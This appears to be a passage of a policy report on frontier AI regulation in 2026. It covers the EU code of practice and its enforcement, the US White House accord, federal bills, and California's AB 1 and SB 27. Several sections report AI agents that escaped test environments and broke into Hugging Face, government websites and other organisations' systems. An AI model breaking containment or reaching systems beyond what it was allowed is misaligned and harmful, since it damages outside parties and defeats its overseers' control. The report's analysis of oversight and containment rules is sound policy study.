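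After release, the company must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of its model. They also get the version with the fewest safeguards and any written reasoning the models produce. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. None of the three American state laws gives outside researchers comparable access, and even the auditors in Illinois do not have to test the model.

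The code also covers more incidents than the state laws. If its model contributes to an incident, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The breach category includes cyberattacks and the theft of model weights, even if nobody is hurt. The Carnegie reviewers' example of unauthorised access to outside databases could therefore count as an incident in Europe.

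The publication clause is the only one in the table that became weaker. Under the European code, a company gives the AI Office its unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it, but the public gets a summary only where necessary. The regulator is better informed, but journalists and rival experts may find it harder to notice when a company has weakened a threshold.

The code has started to influence the frameworks it drew on. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample document for developers, relies mainly on the code and less on existing company policies and California's SB 53.

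### Who signed and who refused

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the AI Act's transparency and copyright rules. The company supported the safety provisions but objected that other parts of the code would damage innovation and that its copyright rules went too far.

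Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The second complaint has some merit, because Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators or a halt. But a duty to "assess and mitigate" a risk means little if a company may release a model whatever the assessment finds. Meta was still bound by Article 55 after refusing to sign, though it could propose another way to comply.

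DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai) are also missing from the list. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), which compared the code with company frameworks, found no public framework from any of the three.

Of the 20 companies that made the Seoul commitments, nine signed the code's safety chapter, including xAI. Most of them already had a framework, so signing required less new work from them than from a company without one. Mistral, an exception, had promised a framework at Seoul but had not published one that METR counted. The code now requires it to have one for any model it sells that carries systemic risk.

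The number of signatures overstates how many companies the safety chapter affects. The chairs wrote the chapter assuming that only 5 to 15 developers would have models with systemic risk. They warned that the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years and asked the Commission to update it. They also wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, a reasonable request given how few specialists Britain had to inspect genetic engineering in the 1970s.

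### Enforcement since August 2026

Article 55 took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it for another year. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can now evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine the company up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, California's threshold for a large company, the maximum fine is at least 15 times California's maximum of $1 million.

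The Commission began in late August by asking leading developers for information about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. 虎嗅网 reports more than 30 recipients.

In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had left their test environments that summer and hacked other organisations. The AI Office had judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported that in its first requests to leading developers, the office asked, among other things, whether they ran models in environments the models could not break out of.

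Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not announced that either company broke the law, and any fine is some time away.

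### Whether the Act covers models under test

The agents escaped during testing, before the companies had put the models on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before they are put on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to development and testing. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service.

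An unnamed Commission official gave a different interpretation, which Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes from the same report. The official said that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's agent broke into, has customers in the EU. The Commission compares the escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory.

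Scannell's reading fits the definition better, because an accidental break-in is not an offer to supply a model to anyone. Under the official's reading, a company would also have no enforceable duty to contain a model until containment had failed. A regulator could punish an escape but could not require better precautions beforehand, even though requiring them is the main purpose of a containment rule.

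But the Commission has other arguments. Article 55 refers to risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. A company must also notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk while still developing it, so at least one duty begins before release. Both points suggest that lawmakers cared about what happens before a sale, although neither removes the exclusion in the definition.

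It is harder to say whether the Act covers models used only inside a company. OpenAI found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in, as Andrš notes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026). She argues that companies cannot assume the Act does not apply to models they never release. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives this some support, because it treats a model as on the market if its developer builds it into a system that the developer sells or puts into service. It makes an exception for purely internal processes, but not for models with systemic risk. The Commission would have a stronger case for applying the Act if OpenAI had put the research model to work in Europe than if staff in California were only testing it.

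The Commission's safest option may be to focus on models that OpenAI and Anthropic already sell. Both companies signed the code, which requires each company's framework to take account of models still in development. A serious incident or near miss is also a reason to reassess the framework. The Commission could therefore ask whether each framework was adequate without having to prove that the escaped model was on the market. But the code only explains how to comply with the Act, so breaching it would not justify a fine unless the Commission could also show a breach of the Act.

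Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU under the Act about the break-in. That makes it somewhat awkward for the company to argue that the Act is irrelevant to the incident, although the code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

Exempting research makes sense because companies need to test dangerous abilities before release, and they might test less if every experimental model carried the full set of legal duties. Ending the exemption only when a product is sold suits most products, which can do little harm to outsiders while they are in the laboratory, but it suits AI agents badly because they can reach other people's computers during testing. A company may also use its most capable model for months without selling it.

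The European Community's two genetic engineering directives of 1990 covered both the release of genetically modified organisms and laboratory work. The AI Act has a counterpart to the release rules but, if Scannell is right, very little that corresponds to the laboratory rules.

California's law applies from the start of training but requires much less than the European rules. A rule that imposed the European duties from the start of training would cover a model while it is being tested, but no government has adopted one for frontier AI.

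## Federal pledges and proposals for mandatory standards in the United States, 2026

The federal government of the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, began by trying to stop the states from regulating AI. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. NIH had also threatened to withhold money, but it did so to make institutions follow safety rules. In the same order, Trump asked officials to draft a bill for Congress that would override state AI laws.

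The order has had little visible effect on frontier AI laws. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the federal government needs either an act of Congress or a victory in court to override one. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, Illinois enacted SB 315 the following July, and California's SB 53 is still in force. CSIS also lists frontier AI bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The order may have discouraged legislators elsewhere from writing bills, but that is hard to observe.

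### Voluntary testing before release

In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early versions of their models for testing before release. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) leads the tests, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements with CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. Biden's reporting rule had required companies to hand over the results of certain tests they had already run. Under the new agreements, officials can run their own tests and may learn more from them, but they can test only the models that companies choose to submit.

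Trump then signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary federal review of new frontier models. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) dates the order to 2 June and reports that the White House went over the resulting framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 3 and 4 August. The framework lets a company submit an advanced model for testing up to 30 days before release, but does not require it to. The White House did not publish the framework, which includes a classified threshold, so outsiders cannot tell when a company has fallen short of it.

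Five Democratic senators objected to this arrangement in a letter that August. They complained of opaque standards and "haphazard responses" to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). They also thought case-by-case regulation could not deal adequately with the risks, according to the Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand. Even people who dislike regulation have some reason to share the complaint about opacity, because companies cannot know in advance what officials will object to if the standard is unpublished.

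### The agents that escaped from tests

That summer an AI agent that OpenAI was testing escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in which one of its models had reached other organisations' systems during a cybersecurity test. Google and OpenAI also disclosed incidents, and OpenAI's agents had broken into or probed American and Australian government websites.

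On 29 September, The New York Times revealed that OpenAI staff had warned of lax supervision during model tests. According to Lau and colleagues, executives dismissed the warnings to avoid delaying releases. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the warnings came months before the Hugging Face break-in.

The incidents exposed a gap in the federal approach. A review in the 30 days before release can find a dangerous ability before customers get it, but these agents did their damage while the companies were still testing them. The incidents also gave more weight to warnings about losing control of AI, which had often sounded hypothetical. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic that month and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives".

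In an essay on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. He promised to give outside evaluators embedded access to Anthropic's systems, and Sam Altman of OpenAI matched the promise the same day. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay but promised nothing similar. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models on 25 September. On 28 September it said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, the latest model it had built.

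Four customers responded with a proposed class action alleging that the companies broke competition law by coordinating a slowdown. According to Lau and colleagues, the suit names Google and Musk's company as well as the two companies that made commitments. Competition law had also limited how far the chemical industry could discipline members of Responsible Care. If the customers win, companies will find it riskier to agree on a pause among themselves, and only a government will be able to impose one safely.

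OpenAI also faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in itself. The plaintiffs accuse it of violating California's computer fraud law and, according to Duball, cite SB 53 to argue that the agent's autonomy is no defence. Their argument would give SB 53 some force in private litigation, although only the attorney general can seek civil penalties under it.

### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

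On 29 September, Trump met AI industry leaders at the White House and signed a one-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Earlier that month he had called warnings about AI safety a "hoax". He published the text as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI. *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026) describes an order he signed the same day to replace the term "AI".

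The table shows the answers to three of the five questions for each of the commitment's four points, as Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes them. For all four points, the answers to the other two questions are that each company must act and that a breach has no formal consequence.

| Point | When? | What must the company do? | Who checks? |
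|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Internal controls | During training and deployment | Monitor models for dangerous abilities and misalignment; make sure they do not hack other systems | The internal team |
| 2. Internal team | Not stated | Give staff the power to make sure the controls work and problems get fixed | The outside auditor and the board committee |
| 3. Outside auditor | Not stated | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the controls | The board committee |
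| 4. Board committee | Not stated | Choose an independent committee of directors to oversee the work and receive reports | Nobody outside the company |

The first point directly addresses the summer's incidents and applies during training, when most earlier American pledges and laws required little. The fourth could also have helped at OpenAI. If executives had dismissed a warning about a test, the internal team or the auditor might have told an independent committee of directors about it.

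But the accord's auditor assesses only whether the controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. Illinois's compulsory audit has the same weakness, but it takes place every year and ends in a published summary. The accord sets no interval between audits and sends the auditor's reports to the board. It also does not require the auditor or the directors to stop an unsafe test.

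#### Compared with the pledges of 2023

In 2023 companies promised to have outsiders test their major new models. In 2026 they made a broader promise, to have outsiders assess the company's controls, which matter because test results are of limited use if nobody acts on them. The 2026 pledge also assigns responsibility to a team and a committee of directors within the company, while the 2023 pledge referred only to companies in general.

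O'Brien and Miller, reporting on the first pledges in July 2023, noted that they did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The new pact also names no auditors, according to Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026).

The companies promised less in other respects. The four points include no equivalent of the 2023 promises to publish each model's limits and safety tests, share information about risks with governments, protect model weights, reward outsiders who find flaws or watermark AI-made images. They also omit the Seoul promise to give up a model if the company cannot keep its risks below a threshold the company has set. Amazon and Microsoft, which made the 2023 pledges, did not sign these.

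The 2023 pledges were explicitly a stopgap until binding rules arrived. The 2026 text makes only a vague reference to future "laws or regulations", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

#### "Morally binding"

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse. Duball noted that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, the agency most likely to enforce a company's public promises. The commission has, however, warned businesses that they cannot shift liability to their AI agents, according to Ethics.dev, an AI news digest.

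The accord's supporters included the vice president, who praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called the accord "in many ways a positive step" but said it left other questions about frontier AI unanswered.

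The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, doubted that a promise could withstand commercial pressure and wanted to give independent evaluations real force, according to Ethics.dev. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm. The record of Responsible Care, which began without outside checks, supports these critics. The accord does add an auditor, but the auditor reports to the company.

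Two of the signatories did not treat the accord as final either. Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta both described it as a start.

### Federal bills

On the same day, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, tried to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, which fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected, according to Warner's office. Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that Warner promised to continue. The objection gives little indication of how many senators would have voted for the bill.

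The accord did not cause the deadlock over a bipartisan bill, though its timing might suggest that companies signed it to head off a law. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) had reported that morning that negotiations were already stuck. The accord may have made the deadlock easier to accept, as the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues would suggest.

The stalled Senate draft would have given AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes it. It would also have overridden state AI laws. Other senators had narrower or more drastic ideas:

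- John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed an AI Emergency Button Act, better known as the "kill switch" bill. He also sought unanimous consent in mid-September and failed to get it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).
- Bernie Sanders, an independent, wanted to ban superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on it.
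- Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on a safety bill of their own, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Hawley separately proposed making companies liable, in some cases criminally, for damage by their agents.
- Cruz was working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the majority leader, John Thune, on biological and nuclear catastrophes. Semafor called their unpublished bill the only one with a chance before 2027.

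Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft in the House in early June, days after Trump's order on voluntary reviews. The draft would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model before deploying it, and tell CAISI about accidents. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* puts the penalty at $1 million per violation.

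These duties closely resemble SB 53, but the draft adds auditors licensed by CAISI. LawAI, a legal research group, explains that the auditors would regularly evaluate whether a company was doing enough to reduce risk. This test is harder than Illinois's, because a company could follow a weak framework perfectly and still fail. Some in the industry objected to the auditing, while the conservative representative Chip Roy objected to preemption, calling it a "non-starter".

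Another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require incident reports within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in the House draft, and create a public register of large frontier developers. It defines a serious incident through four separate triggers, and *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that three of them require no harm. The bill would also have Congress's auditors report every year on whether AI auditors remain independent of the industry they audit.

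Congress has enacted none of these proposals. Any that members have formally introduced will lapse when its term ends in early January 2027.

### California's report on mandatory standards

California published its own plan on 18 November. Newsom had ordered state officials to recommend changes to its AI safety laws, with advice from four experts. One of them, Gillian Hadfield, co-wrote *Regulatory Markets*, which proposes that governments license private regulators and make companies use them. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the main recommendations:

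1. The state, and not the companies, should set minimum safety standards.
2. Independent bodies should test and verify models throughout training, development and deployment.
3. Companies should report more kinds of incident and have verified ways to shut their models down, and the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
4. The state should have power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops more powerful versions of itself.

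The recommendations address the main weakness of SB 53, which lets each company set its own standards. They would also cover models being tested, which lawyers doubt the EU's AI Act does. Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 two years earlier, cited dozens of incidents in which models had escaped from tests. He criticised Trump for leaving regulation to the companies, "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse".

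The fourth recommendation defines recursive self-improvement, the subject of Asilomar principle 22, and identifies a possible regulator. The governor's office describes the danger as a model that can design its own successor "without human input". Legislators would have to tighten that phrase, because a company could have one engineer approve each step and say that a human was still involved.

### AB 1 and SB 27

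On 7 December, less than three weeks later, California legislators introduced two bills based on the report. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who enforces SB 53, is a formal co-sponsor of both. Mowshowitz (2026) reviews and supports both bills in *RTFB*.

AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review and Enforcement Act, would rewrite SB 53. Its author is Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. The Assembly's speaker, Robert Rivas, is a co-author, which improves the bill's chances of passing. The bill would lower the computing threshold to 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the figure in the EU's AI Act, and count recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. It would also provide for emergency shutdowns, create a California Frontier AI Preparedness Center and place independent evaluators inside companies.

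Amodei and Altman had voluntarily promised embedded evaluators in September, so this clause went from a pledge to a bill in under three months. NIH set up an advisory committee about as quickly after the Berg letter, but its rules took almost two years. AB 1 is still a bill, and the evaluators may lose some of their access before it becomes law.

SB 27, by Senator Josh Becker, is much stricter. It would limit the share of a company's computing power that could go to AI research and development, require minimum spending on safety and security, and delay the use of new models for AI research. It could also lead to limits on how fast or how far a model's abilities may advance, and the government would decide when to change those limits.

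If the limit on research were 30 per cent, a company with 100,000 chips could use 30,000 of them for research. If it bought another 100,000 to serve its customers, it could use 60,000 for research without breaking the limit. A percentage cap therefore restrains a growing company less than it first appears, which may be why the bill also allows for limits on speed. Those would be harder to enforce because they depend on measuring a model's abilities, and Anthropic has revised its own definition of accelerated AI research twice this year.

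Mowshowitz expects good objections to SB 27 and would not have backed such a bill a year ago, because he feared officials would implement it badly. He now thinks self-improving AI could arrive too soon to wait for a better bill. Several employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind welcomed one or both bills, though not on behalf of their companies. One, who posts as Roon, liked AB 1 but had doubts about the computing caps in SB 27. A third bill, SB 11, would impose an outright moratorium.

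### Clauses that have returned

Many of these proposals revive clauses that governors or legislators had removed from earlier state bills.

| Clause | Where it was lost | Where it has returned |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | SB 1047; earlier versions of SB 53 and the RAISE Act | House draft; California report; AB 1 |
| Shutdown of a dangerous model | SB 1047 | California report; AB 1; Kennedy's bill |
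| Government power to stop an unsafe model | SB 1047; RAISE Act as passed | Senate draft |
| Incident reports where nobody has been hurt | RAISE Act as passed | FRONTIER Act |
| State body that sets standards | SB 1047 | California report |

Some of the deleted clauses have returned in stronger form. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, while the California report would also let the state order a shutdown. An evaluator with continuous access inside a company would probably see more than an auditor who checks compliance afterwards. The cap on self-improvement has no precedent among the deleted clauses and goes well beyond the "strict safety and control measures" of principle 22.

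The agent incidents are the most likely reason for the revival, since legislators had access to the wording of the old bills throughout. The incidents also weakened the argument that the dangers were speculative. The practical objections to the same clauses remain, such as the shortage of qualified auditors and the difficulty of defining an unreasonable risk, although California's two auditing laws of September address the shortage.

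California's constitution normally prevents a committee from hearing a bill until 30 days after its introduction, so the legislature will not consider AB 1 or SB 27 before January 2027. Newsom leaves office that month, and his successor will decide whether to sign them. Congress could still override both. If it passed a law like the House draft, which would preempt state rules for three years, California might enact AB 1 but be unable to enforce it until about 2030.
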